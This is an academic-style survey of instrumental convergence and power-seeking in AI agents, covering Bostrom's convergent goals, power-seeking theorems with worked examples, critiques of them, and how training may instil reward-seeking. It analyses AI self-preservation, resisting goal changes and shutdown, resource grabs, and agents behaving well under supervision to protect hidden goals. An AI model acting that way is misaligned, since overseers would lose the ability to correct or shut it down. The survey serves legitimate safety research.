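Bostrom thought "drive" was a misleading word because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some instrumental goals help achieve many different final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that these goals are useful.

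Nick Bostrom gave five examples of goals that would help agents with many different final goals: self-preservation, goal-content integrity, cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. He also described circumstances in which an agent would not pursue them.

An agent has a reason to preserve itself because it can usually do more for its goal if it still exists. This applies only if the goal extends into the future, and it doesn't always require one particular body to survive. For a program that can make exact copies of itself, it may not matter which copy continues, as long as one does.

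*Goal-content integrity* means keeping the same final goals. If someone reprograms a pi calculator to count grains of sand, it will calculate fewer digits of pi, so by its present goal it should resist. Bostrom thought that for software this could matter even more than survival. But an agent whose goals can be inspected may do better by coming to value promise-keeping for its own sake, because others can then trust it enough to make a deal. Omohundro had mentioned a similar case, which he credited to Carl Shulman, in which an agent deters attackers by making itself value retaliation. An agent might also change its goals because others want it to, because it wants to become compassionate, or because part of its goal takes up a lot of memory and will almost never matter.

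*Cognitive enhancement* helps because better reasoning leads to better decisions, and for similar reasons agents will value many kinds of information. But an agent with easy access to reliable experts may not need to know much itself. Bostrom's example of an animal that stops needing its intelligence is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. Omohundro thought a self-improving system would try to fix even irrationalities that nobody was exploiting, if doing so did not take too many resources. Bostrom disagreed, because an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having slightly inconsistent beliefs and may save effort by leaving them alone.

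Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials and energy, which is why *technological perfection* is on the list. The agent must still weigh the benefits against the time and resources needed to develop the technology and learn to use it. Whether a technology is better also depends on whose goals we consider. Mechanised looms made cloth production more efficient, but handloom weavers had good reason to oppose machines that would make their skills obsolete. Even an agent with no serious rivals might avoid a technology that could later help rebels.

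Resources are useful because, with advanced enough technology, an agent can turn matter and energy into almost anything. Bostrom considers an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still use material from elsewhere to build defences for the planet and computers for planning how to run it. If self-replicating probes let the agent expand with little effort, even a small benefit would justify expanding. However, expansion may take too much effort for an agent without such technology, and an agent that starts late may find that competitors have already taken everything within reach.

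Curiosity is not one of Bostrom's five instrumental values. Cognitive enhancement comes closest, since it covers useful information, and technological perfection would require research, but in both cases the agent seeks knowledge because it is useful. Bostrom includes scientific curiosity among the human final values that we can't assume a superintelligent machine would share. Omohundro's list has an "exploration drive", but its purpose is to find resources before anyone else does. He also expected agents to acquire information through trade, spying, break-ins and better sensors. His earlier paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), lists creativity as one of four drives, but that isn't curiosity either, because an agent can invent things without valuing what it learns.

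### Giving the argument a mathematical form

Omohundro and Bostrom argued from examples. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model that divides the universe into separate regions. An agent cares about what happens in some regions but not others, and the resources it holds determine which actions it can take.

In the model, extra resources never harm the agent, because it can leave them unused. Suppose it could build solar panels in a region it doesn't care about, and the panels would eventually produce more energy than building them uses. If the agent has resources to spare for the construction, building the panels can't make its best plan worse. If the best plan needs more energy than the agent already has, it will build them. The agent's indifference to the region does not protect the people who live there, because it will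 leave the region alone only if its goal gives it a reason to. The agent can also trade, but it will do so only while trade brings in more than taking the resources by force or other means.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that resources can only lead to "more freedom of action", which is close to Wissner-Gross's phrase. But in their model, freedom of action is valuable only for what the agent can do with it.

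Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that most of the proposed convergent goals, including survival, resources, information and better reasoning, are ways of gaining power, meaning the ability to achieve one's aims. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, had already defined power precisely and proved conditions under which agents with different goals would tend to seek it.

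They work with *Markov decision processes*, a standard model in which an agent moves among a set of states, and its present state and action determine the probabilities of the next one. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) E [ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Here V*(s) is the largest total reward that an agent starting from s can expect for a given reward function, and γ is the discount factor. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there and can't change it. The factor (1 − γ) / γ turns the remaining total into an average per step, and E averages over many possible reward functions. Power is therefore how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over a wide range of possible goals, if it pursued each goal in the best possible way.

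### A fork that leads to one end state or three

Suppose an agent reaches a fork in a road. The left branch leads to a single end state, and the right branch leads to a junction where the agent can choose among three end states. Once the agent enters an end state, it stays there. Each end state has a reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely and each reward independent of the others. The agent knows the rewards and cares about its average reward in the long run, so it can ignore what happens on the way.

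Each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best. Three of them are on the right, so the right branch is best for three quarters of reward functions.

The power of the left end state is the average of a single reward, 0.5. At the junction on the right, the agent can choose the best of three rewards. The chance that all three are below some number x is x³, so the chance that the best one is above x is 1 − x³. Adding this up from x = 0 to x = 1 gives an average best reward of 1 − ¼, or 0.75, so the right branch has more power.

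The share of goals that favour a branch and the power of that branch are different quantities, although both are three quarters here. If the left branch also had a junction leading to two end states, its power would be 0.67 and the right branch's would still be 0.75, but the right branch would be best for only 60% of reward functions. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which the route to the state with more power, 0.75 against 0.67, is best for only a third of reward functions.

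Averaging over unknown goals resembles Kreps's account of flexibility, in which a diner likes a varied menu because next week's tastes are uncertain. But the agent at the fork, unlike the diner, knows what it wants, and only someone predicting its choice is uncertain. An agent whose favourite end state is on the right takes the branch with more options because that branch contains the option it wants, and it gets no benefit from the other two end states.

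### What "most" means

The calculation of 0.75 depends on the assumption about how the rewards vary, but the theorem relies on symmetry instead. If the reward is 0.9 on the left and the rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on the right, the left branch is best. Swapping the 0.9 with the 0.2 makes the right branch best. Every assignment that favours the left has a partner that favours the right, so among all the ways of arranging the same rewards, at least as many favour the right as the left. The argument works because the right branch contains a copy of the left branch plus extra options.

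Turner and colleagues describe this as a vote. They take a reward function, list every distinct way of assigning its rewards to the states, and ask which action each version favours. The larger branch wins for "most" reward functions in the sense that it never loses this vote, whichever reward function they start with. If we consider only the end states at the fork, the votes look like this:

| Rewards for the four end states | Votes for right | Votes for left | Ties |
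|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 and 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| All equal | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The vote can therefore end in a tie, and a branch with "most" of the votes may have fewer than three quarters of them. Each arrangement of rewards also counts once, regardless of how likely anyone is to build an agent with those rewards.

Turner and colleagues apply a version of this argument to agents that care about long-run average reward. Such agents tend to end up in whichever part of their world contains the larger set of possible long-run outcomes. Staying on usually leads to many such outcomes and being switched off to one permanent state, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, without its usual scoring. If Pac-Man goes left and a ghost catches him, the game ends in a single final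 state, but if he goes the other way he can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions over those states therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the real score.

The result concerns perfect decision-makers, and critiques such as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) dispute whether we can learn much from it about the systems people build.

### Does intelligence come first, or the search for options?

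In an interview with io9, Wissner-Gross suggested that intelligence emerges from the effort to take control of all possible futures. He described the usual story as one in which people build a very intelligent machine that then decides to take over the world, and said "we may have gotten the order of dependence all wrong". He repeated this in his TEDx talk, where, according to Amara's transcript, he called the urge to control all possible futures a more fundamental principle than intelligence.

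Omohundro and Bostrom conclude that an agent that already has a goal and plans well will usually seek options. Wissner-Gross argues in the other direction, concluding that intelligent behaviour will follow from a push toward keeping many futures open, without a goal or a planner. Either claim could be true without the other, so showing that intelligent agents seek options wouldn't show that seeking options produces intelligence.

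If Kappen is right that the causal entropic force in the original simulations is zero, the force can't produce intelligence, but an agent that finds its route by ordinary search will still turn right at the fork for three quarters of reward functions. Alternatively, suppose some measure of future variety does reliably produce tool use and cooperation, but every goal requires equipment that is useless for anything else. Wissner-Gross could then be right about the origin of intelligence, but agents with different goals would have no reason to collect the same equipment.

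For the same reason, evidence of convergence doesn't confirm Wissner-Gross's account. Turner and colleagues assume that their agents choose the best policy, so their theorem can't explain where that ability comes from. Observations of real agents would be more informative, but only if Wissner-Gross's account and Omohundro's led to different predictions. If several AI systems with unrelated tasks all began to hoard computing power, that would be evidence against the view that capable agents don't care about options. It would not favour Wissner-Gross over Omohundro, because both would have expected it.

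The fork offers a better test. If agents seek options only as a means, the quarter of agents whose favourite end state is on the left should go left. An agent that maximises path entropy would always go right, whatever the rewards. If it picks at random among the end states on each branch, the three on the right give an entropy of ln 3 (1.10 nats), while the single one on the left gives zero. Wissner-Gross can't explain a left turn as a way to reach more options later, because nothing lies beyond an end state.

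### When an agent can stop keeping its options open

Suppose an agent takes the right branch and can wait at the junction for as long as it likes. It gets no reward at the junction and a reward of 0.9 per step in its favourite end state. Each step of waiting would forgo that reward, so the agent goes straight to that end state and stays there. This reduces its possible end states from three to one, but the agent gives up nothing it wanted.

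An agent that always moves to the state with the highest path entropy, looking five steps ahead, would wait at the junction. It has 16 possible paths from there: it can wait the whole time, or enter any of the three end states at any of the five steps. If the paths are equally likely, their entropy is ln 16, or 2.77 nats. Inside an end state there is only one path, so the entropy is zero. After each step of waiting, the agent again has 16 paths ahead, so it keeps waiting. The formula that Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed has nothing that marks a goal as achieved, so the agent never has a reason to enter an end state.

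The two agents would also behave differently in a pair of connected rooms. Turner and colleagues note that if an agent can stay in either of two states or alternate between them, alternating is never strictly better than settling in the more rewarding one. An entropy maximiser has no reason to settle in one room, because being able to move between them gives it more possible paths.

Some agents would keep gathering options indefinitely even if they valued them only as a means. An agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible will never finish, so more computers will always be useful to it. But if it had no better use for its last fuel, it would burn that fuel to calculate another digit, even though it would then be unable to do anything else.

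An agent may keep gathering resources even if its goal is limited. Bostrom imagines one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could gather more resources to check its count, because each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. If nothing else it could do were worth more, it would go on checking forever. A small penalty for each check would make it stop. Suppose the agent starts with a 1% chance of having miscounted, and each check makes that chance ten times smaller. The first check raises its probability of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If the penalty for each check is equivalent to lowering that probability by 0.01 percentage points, the agent will stop after two.

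## How much do the power-seeking theorems predict about real agents?

At the fork in the road, three quarters of reward functions favoured the branch with three end states. Suppose a designer trains an agent and rewards it only for reaching the single end state on the left. If the training works, the agent will go left every time. The three-quarters figure describes a large collection of possible agents, and the designer has built only one.

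More lopsided odds don't change this. Suppose a game can last 1,000 steps, and each of 1,000 possible reward functions rewards quitting at a different step. At step 40, the agent does best to keep playing under 960 of them and to quit under only one. A designer who wants an agent that quits at step 40 can still get one by rewarding it for quitting then.

The philosopher David Thorstad develops this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He imagines an agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most ways of swapping those values among the states would produce an agent that prefers to stay on. But the agent acts on the values it has, so we can infer little about what it will do from the swaps alone.

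Swapping the values an agent assigns to different outcomes would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with different values, which Thorstad doubts is generally true. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he does not think those values could easily have been reversed. If blackmailing and murdering her are added to his options, more of the possible swaps favour a crime, but he is hardly more likely to commit one.

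The best reply is that developers do not choose an agent's values directly. They reward its behaviour in a limited set of situations, where many different goals would earn the same rewards. We should then ask whether most of those goals, rather than most possible goals, favour keeping options open. Answering that requires a result about trained agents, which are never perfect decision-makers.

### Agents that fall short of the best policy

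Turner and colleagues proved their theorem for optimal policies and left learned policies for future work. In the post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner had also softened an early statement of the idea, calling one relationship he had shown between the two concepts "a bit tautological" because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable. He still thought there was a good chance that a fully general theorem existed.

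Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that even a non-optimal agent will tend to seek power if its way of making decisions is *retargetable*, roughly meaning that changing a setting, such as its goal, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to a larger one. One of their examples is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6, picks option A if the number is 1, and otherwise picks option B. The rule does not optimise anything, but five of its six settings lead to B. A rule that always picks A is not retargetable.

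Suppose an agent at the fork accepts any end state worth at least 0.5 and chooses at random among those that qualify. If the four rewards are 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, three end states qualify. Averaged over every way of assigning the rewards to the end states, this agent goes right three quarters of the time, as the perfect agent does.

The extension deals with the objection about optimality, but it still counts settings regardless of how likely each is. If an engineer sets the number to 1, the rule picks A.

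The original theorem about choices also applies to two actions only if no other action can lead to the states they lead to. Many everyday decisions fail this condition. An agent deciding whether to buy more memory today can usually wait and buy it tomorrow, so we can't use the theorem to predict whether the agent will buy now.

### Goals that fit the same training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply retargetability to the goals that training leaves open. They assume a trained agent has learned some goal that fits the rewards it received, then consider what happens when it faces shutdown in a new situation.

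Suppose the agent never encountered shutdown or a certain charging bay during training. Swapping the values it gives to those two states would not have changed its training rewards, so both versions of the goal fit its training equally well. But the agent can collect the value of shutdown only once, whereas it can collect the value of the charging bay at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, receiving a reward at every step forever is worth ten times as much as receiving it once.

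| Value of shutdown | Value per step in the bay | Total for shutdown | Total for the bay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 5 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.1 | 50 | Bay |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 10 | Bay |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 50 | Bay |

The first two rows are one pair of swapped goals, and the last two are another. If the values are positive, every goal that favours shutdown has a partner that favours the bay, and in some pairs both goals favour the bay. Most of the goals that fit the training therefore favour avoiding shutdown.

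This is a much better answer to Thorstad than the original theorem, because it counts only goals that training could have produced. But it doesn't show which of those goals training will produce. A learning system might consistently pick up goals that are simple, or that resemble human values it has read about, and those could be a small minority of the goals that fit the training. The argument also weakens if developers reward the agent during training for accepting shutdown, because the swap would then change the rewards. It applies best to situations that developers failed to anticipate.

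### Counting sheep

Thorstad (2024) argued in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face five challenges. One of the challenges in his 2026 paper is to the counting. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in.

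Suppose we replace the single end state on the left of the fork with 12 dreams. The agent then has 15 end states to choose from, and the left branch is best for 80% of reward functions instead of 25%. If this were a good prediction about real agents, we could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. But a sensible agent might treat all 12 dreams as much the same, in which case the left branch in effect still has one end state. The size of a branch would then depend on which differences the agent cares about.

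A defender can accept the second alternative and reply that few goals concern the ways dreams differ, while many concern things that money and computing power change. This reply is plausible, but it assumes something about what agents are likely to want, and the theorem was attractive partly because it seemed not to need such an assumption. Thorstad therefore concludes that the argument needs more substantial assumptions about an agent's motives and training.

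### What follows from random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to work out how a rational agent would tend to choose if its goals were random. He found that it would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance, toward preserving its present desires, and toward keeping its options open.

A choice between three buttons shows the first bias. Two of the buttons each lead to a guaranteed outcome, and the third tosses a coin between two other outcomes. If the agent's values for the four outcomes are random numbers between 0 and 1, the coin button is the best choice 29% of the time and each of the others 35%. This is because the coin button's value is an average of two numbers, which is less likely to be very high than a single number. The bias is slight here, and it disappears if we remove one of the other two buttons, because the remaining two are equally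 likely to be best.

A bias against leaving things to chance could count against a risky attempt to seize power. The bias toward keeping options open doesn't clearly favour a takeover either. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering people might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. He also distinguishes a bias toward keeping options open from a bias toward making them as likely as possible to stay open. An agent could have the first without building defences against every conceivable threat to its plans.

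Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea of convergence but sees limits to what it can predict. Power is useful whatever an agent wants only if one option gives it more power regardless of its goal, and he argues that in many situations the options can't be ranked this way. Suppose an agent can control either a city's hospitals or its printing presses. Each would let it do things the other would not, so we can't say which it will choose without knowing its goal.

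If the agent could control the whole city, including both, the ranking would be much clearer. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence is more likely to predict the behaviour of agents that have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This is a problem for critics and defenders alike, because an agent's ordinary choices may be poor evidence of what it would do if it could gain far more power.

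Bostrom's version of the thesis also assumes that some means promote a wide range of goals. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that it therefore needs an account of what promoting a goal is. The obvious account is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Suppose a chess robot has a 60% chance of winning tomorrow if it does nothing today, 62% if it earns money for a lesson, and 65% if it practises. Earning money promotes winning compared with doing nothing, but not compared with practising. Sharadin considers this kind of account and another based on how well an action fits a goal, and concludes that neither supports a dangerous form of convergence.

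Turner and colleagues avoid the difficulty by asking only which action is best. Their result therefore covers fewer cases than Bostrom's examples suggest, because a resource can be useful for almost every goal even if getting it isn't the best next step for most of them.

### Does a rational agent have to keep its goals?

A separate objection concerns goal preservation, one of Bostrom's convergent goals. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, but not to preserve those goals. An agent that drops a goal does not violate this requirement, because from then on it no longer has the goal and so need not take the means to it.

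At noon, the pi calculator from the earlier example can press a button that will make it want to count grains of sand instead. If it presses the button, it will spend the afternoon counting sand, which is what it will want to do by then. Someone might object that at noon it still wants digits of pi, and pressing the button is a very bad way to get them.

Whether the objection works depends on how the agent values the future. A critic quoted in a discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* thinks that AI systems will plausibly judge later events by their current values, partly because people roughly do so and we have no good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Such an agent would refuse to press the button. Its refusal would then come from a preference about the future, where Bostrom attributed it to rationality, and developers could in principle build an agent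 without that preference.

Southan also rejects an appeal to morality. An agent that believed sand-counting was wrong might have a reason not to become a sand-counter. But Bostrom's thesis is supposed to cover agents with any goals, so it cannot assume that they have moral beliefs.

### Wanting power and wanting it enough

An agent may not pursue power even when it knows power would be useful. Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate. The first is that some means would help with a wide range of goals, the second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue those means, and the third is that they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

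Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation states. A state may seek power without trying to wipe out all its competitors, because it may care at least a little about people elsewhere. The three are sympathetic to the idea that AI systems could want some power but not enough to seek human extinction.

But a machine might lack these other concerns. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent indifferent to a region has no reason to spare it. Training has also produced the wrong goal in some well-known cases. In one that Thorstad describes, developers rewarded an agent for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. He thinks such cases show little about advanced systems, because most of them involve very simple ones, while language models understand morality quite well. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether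 it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

A system's sensible answer to a question is weak evidence of how it will act on its own, since it can know that something is wrong and still do it. But the reply that an agent may not care is also incomplete, because whether it comes to care about anything besides its main task depends on how people train it, which the theorems don't address.

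### Convergence through training

Training could also make agents seek resources without any reasoning about means and ends. Thorstad cites an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When they put it in a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. An agent that collected keys only to open chests would have stopped once it had enough. Collecting keys had been associated with reward so often in training that the agent kept doing it even when it no longer helped to open chests.

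Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how such habits spread in reinforcement learning, the kind of training that makes rewarded actions more likely. They derive an equation that biologists already use for natural selection, called the Price equation. For a trait that we can observe in an agent's behaviour, it reduces to

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

T is the average level of the trait, and ΔT is how much it changes in one training step. The score s measures how strongly a particular attempt shows the trait, and ω is the probability of that attempt after the step divided by its probability before. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive if attempts with a higher s also tend to have a higher ω.

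Suppose an agent gathers spare tools in 20% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed more often than the rest. A training step makes each of them 1.2 times as likely and each of the others 0.95 times as likely. The agent now gathers spare tools 24% of the time. The covariance between gathering tools and these multipliers is 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04, which equals the change. The developers did not reward gathering tools, and the agent did not have to work out that tools are useful. If the tools made no difference to success, the covariance would tend to be zero and training would not favour the habit.

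Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a user's hint attached. They rewarded only correct answers. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the tests, and the equation closely tracked the change. They also trained a much simpler program with a fixed list of possible actions. Traits became more common if they went along with good actions and less common if they went along with bad ones, but a trait missing from the list could not spread.

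Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for measuring the pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

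This may be because varied training gives general habits more chances to improve than local tricks. Suppose developers run 10,000 training attempts. If all are in one environment, a trick that works only there and a general habit can each benefit from all 10,000. If the developers spread the attempts evenly over 100 environments, each local trick gets only 100 chances to improve, while a habit that helps everywhere still gets 10,000.

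The blog post *Physics of RL* makes a similar argument with a toy model. In each environment, an attempt either involves reasoning about how to get reward or relies on a local skill. The average reward is

p × (reward when seeking reward) + (1 − p) × (reward from local skill)

where p is the probability that the agent reasons about reward. If p starts out tiny, the agent may perfect its local skill before reward-seeking catches on. But if reward-seeking carries over between environments better than local skills do, adding environments strengthens it until it wins. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments this takes. In the simulations the relationship was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplied the number of environments needed by about the same factor.

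The post mentions that the same reasoning could apply to power-seeking as a means to other goals. This would require that gathering power raise the reward in a large enough share of the training environments, and whether it does is an open question. If every task comes with fixed tools and a strict time limit, an agent that looks for more tools will waste time, and training will discourage the habit. The model also assumes that the general strategy starts with an advantage and transfers at least as well as local skills. Many useful habits are general without being reward-seeking. Arithmetic, as a reader of the post pointed out, also helps across environments.

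Researchers disagree about whether training would also favour agents that seek power for some distant goal of their own. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that it would, because such an agent would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise anything else, and the rewards for good behaviour would reinforce its goal. But Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* notes that an agent that pursues reward only for the sake of a distant goal needs extra reasoning to check whether reward still serves that goal. If the agent never uses that reasoning in training, it may lose it and end up simply wanting reward.

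A model's starting point also matters, because training tends to amplify what the model already does. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer". Two models could therefore develop different habits from the same training. For example, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that reward-seeking grew during the training of one OpenAI model, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce this growth in a different model.

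### What a defender can still claim

None of the critics denies that money, computing power and freedom from interference would help with many goals. A defender can therefore still claim that an agent will take extra resources if it plans well, even if imperfectly, has a goal that more resources would serve, and can get them without giving up much else it cares about. If Tarsney is right, this prediction also becomes more reliable the more power is available. Developers can't rule out this behavior just by giving the agent a harmless-sounding goal, since even calculating pi takes computing power.

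Suppose a company asks an AI agent to fix a fault in its software and offers it administrator access to every machine. If access has no downside for the agent and might help, we can reasonably predict that the agent will accept. It is much harder to predict that the agent will break into the machines if the company refuses, because we would have to know what its training rewarded when it was denied access, and whether it cares about anything besides fixing the fault.

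## Would a capable agent seek information whatever its goal?

The case that a capable agent would seek information is stronger than the case that it would seek power. The power-seeking theorems cover most reward functions, in a special sense of "most", while the main result about information covers every goal an agent could have. That result also has conditions, which show when an agent does better not to seek information.

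Suppose an agent can choose between a safe act worth 5 and a risky one worth 12 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The units could be games of chess won or millions of digits of pi. The risky act is worth 3.6 on average, so an agent that has to choose blind takes the 5. If it can first find out for free whether the risky act will pay, it takes the 12 when it will and the 5 when it won't, and expects

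0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 5 = 7.1

The value of information is therefore 2.1. It depends on the size of the risky prize:

| Risky prize | Expected without looking | Expected with a free look | Value of the look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| 12 | 5 | 7.1 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 6 | 9.5 | 3.5 |

If the prize is 5 or less, the agent has no reason to give up the safe act whatever it sees, so it gains nothing by looking. If the prize is 20, the agent would gamble even without looking, but looking still helps because it lets the agent take the safe act when there is no prize to win.

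Evidence is often unreliable. If a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, its value for the prize of 12 falls from 2.1 to 0.98. A test that is right 60% of the time still provides evidence, but it is worth nothing to the agent because a positive result only raises the chance of the prize from 30% to 39%. The agent needs about 42% before the risky act is the better choice, so it takes the safe 5 whatever the result.

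### Good's theorem

The British statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in a note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. As Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good answered by considering how people use probabilities. An agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. It expects to do better unless some single act would be best, or tied for best, whatever the observation showed.

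The proof uses the small table below. Each entry is the value of an act in one case multiplied by the probability of that case.

| | Prize there (30%) | No prize (70%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe act | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Risky act | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Best in each column | 3.6 | 3.5 | 7.1 |

An agent that chooses without looking has to pick a whole row, while one that looks first can pick the best entry in each column. Those best entries total at least as much as any row, because each entry in a row is at most as large as the best entry in its column. This holds for any number of acts and results.

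Before Good, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version of this argument in the 1920s but never published it. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, which Torsell thinks later writers overlooked.

The proof holds whatever the utilities measure, so it doesn't require counting goals or deciding which ones are likely. But the theorem doesn't imply that agents with different goals will want the same facts. For example, a burglar and a night watchman both want to know whether the back door is locked, but the watchman may be the only one who cares when his shift ends.

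### When it is better not to look

Good's argument assumes that observing takes nothing away from the agent's payoff. If looking in the first example reduced the payoff by 3, the agent should not look, because the information adds only 2.1. The time and computing power that looking requires also count against it.

The proof also assumes that gathering information changes nothing except what the agent knows. Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. He learns that the match was dry, but he has used it up by the time he needs it.

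An agent can also lose by gathering information if other people know it has done so. Suppose a seller has a sealed box that is equally likely to contain something worth 10 to him or nothing, and a buyer would value the same contents at 12. If neither has looked, they can trade at 5.5 and both expect to gain. If the seller looks in secret, he can keep a full box and sell an empty one, which raises his average to 7.75. But if the buyer knows he has looked, and he can't prove what he saw, she will suspect that any box he offers for 5.5 is empty and refuse to buy it. He is left with a box worth 5 on average, which is 0.5 less than he would have got by not looking.

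Information that everyone receives at once can also do harm. *The Value of Information in Risk-Sharing Environments with Unawareness* (2018) cites a standard result of the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Edward Schlee that when people who dislike risk are fully insured, public information makes all of them worse off. For example, two farmers who know that a flood will destroy one of their crops, but not which, can agree to share whatever survives. If a forecast named the field before they made the deal, the farmer whose crop was safe would have no reason to share. A forecast due before the deal would therefore leave each farmer with an even chance of losing everything.

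Good's theorem also requires an agent to trust its future beliefs and choices. The agent must regard its future beliefs as the result of learning. Skyrms gives the example of Ulysses, who expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are safe. If Ulysses regarded that change as learning, then on the supposition that he will later put the danger at under 10%, he would now put it at under 10% too. He doesn't, so he has good reason to block his ears. The theorem also fails for someone who expects to learn the truth and then deliberately choose the worst act.

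Even a capable agent may refuse free information if it follows *evidential decision theory*, which rates an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. Skyrms's example is Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that it would also take a transparent box containing $1,000. Suppose she is right 90% of the time. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box, because doing so is good evidence that the million is there, and expects $900,000. Now suppose she offers to let the agent look inside the opaque box before choosing. Whatever it sees, it will then take both boxes, because doing so adds $1,000. But agents that take both boxes usually find the opaque one empty, so accepting the offer lowers the expected winnings to $101,000, and the agent declines. Skyrms shows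 that Good's theorem holds for *causal decision theory*, which counts only what an act brings about, provided that the information is free and affects only the agent's beliefs about the state of the world.

### Learning by trying

Often an agent can learn an option's value only by trying it, and each try uses up a turn. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.5 per pull. There is a 30% chance that a second, untried lever gives 1 on every pull. Otherwise it always gives 0, so a single pull is enough to tell which kind it is.

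With two pulls, trying the unknown lever first brings 0.95 on average, while pulling the known one twice brings 1.0. With three pulls, trying the unknown lever first brings an average of 1.6, compared with 1.5 for the known one, and with a hundred pulls it brings 64.65, compared with 50. The agent is equally ignorant in all three cases, but with only two pulls it has too few left to make good use of what it learns. Researchers call this the trade-off between *exploration* and *exploitation*.

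Some problems of this type have an exact rule, which Scully and Terenin (2025) explain in *The Gittins Index*. The rule gives each uncertain option an index, which is the sure payment that would leave an agent indifferent between taking the payment and trying the option. The agent always picks the option with the highest index. With a discount factor of 0.9, the unknown lever has an index of 0.81, although its average payoff is only 0.3, so the agent should try it unless the known lever pays more than 0.81.

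In their main example, an agent has an open box containing 10 and can pay 1 each to open two others. Box A contains 14 half the time and box B contains 18 one time in five, and otherwise they are empty. The agent can keep the contents of only one box. If it could open just one more, A would be better, with an expected gain of 1 against 0.6 for B. But B has the higher index, 13 against 12, where a box's index is the amount in hand at which opening it would just break even. Opening B first leaves the agent with 11.4 on average, against 11.3 for opening A first. An agent that opens A first and finds 14 has no reason to pay for B, so it misses any chance of the 18. An agent that already holds 13.5 should open neither.

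The rule is optimal only under conditions such as that the contents of one box reveal nothing about another and that the agent must open a box before taking what is inside. Scully and Terenin recommend it more widely because it often does well even where nobody can prove it is optimal.

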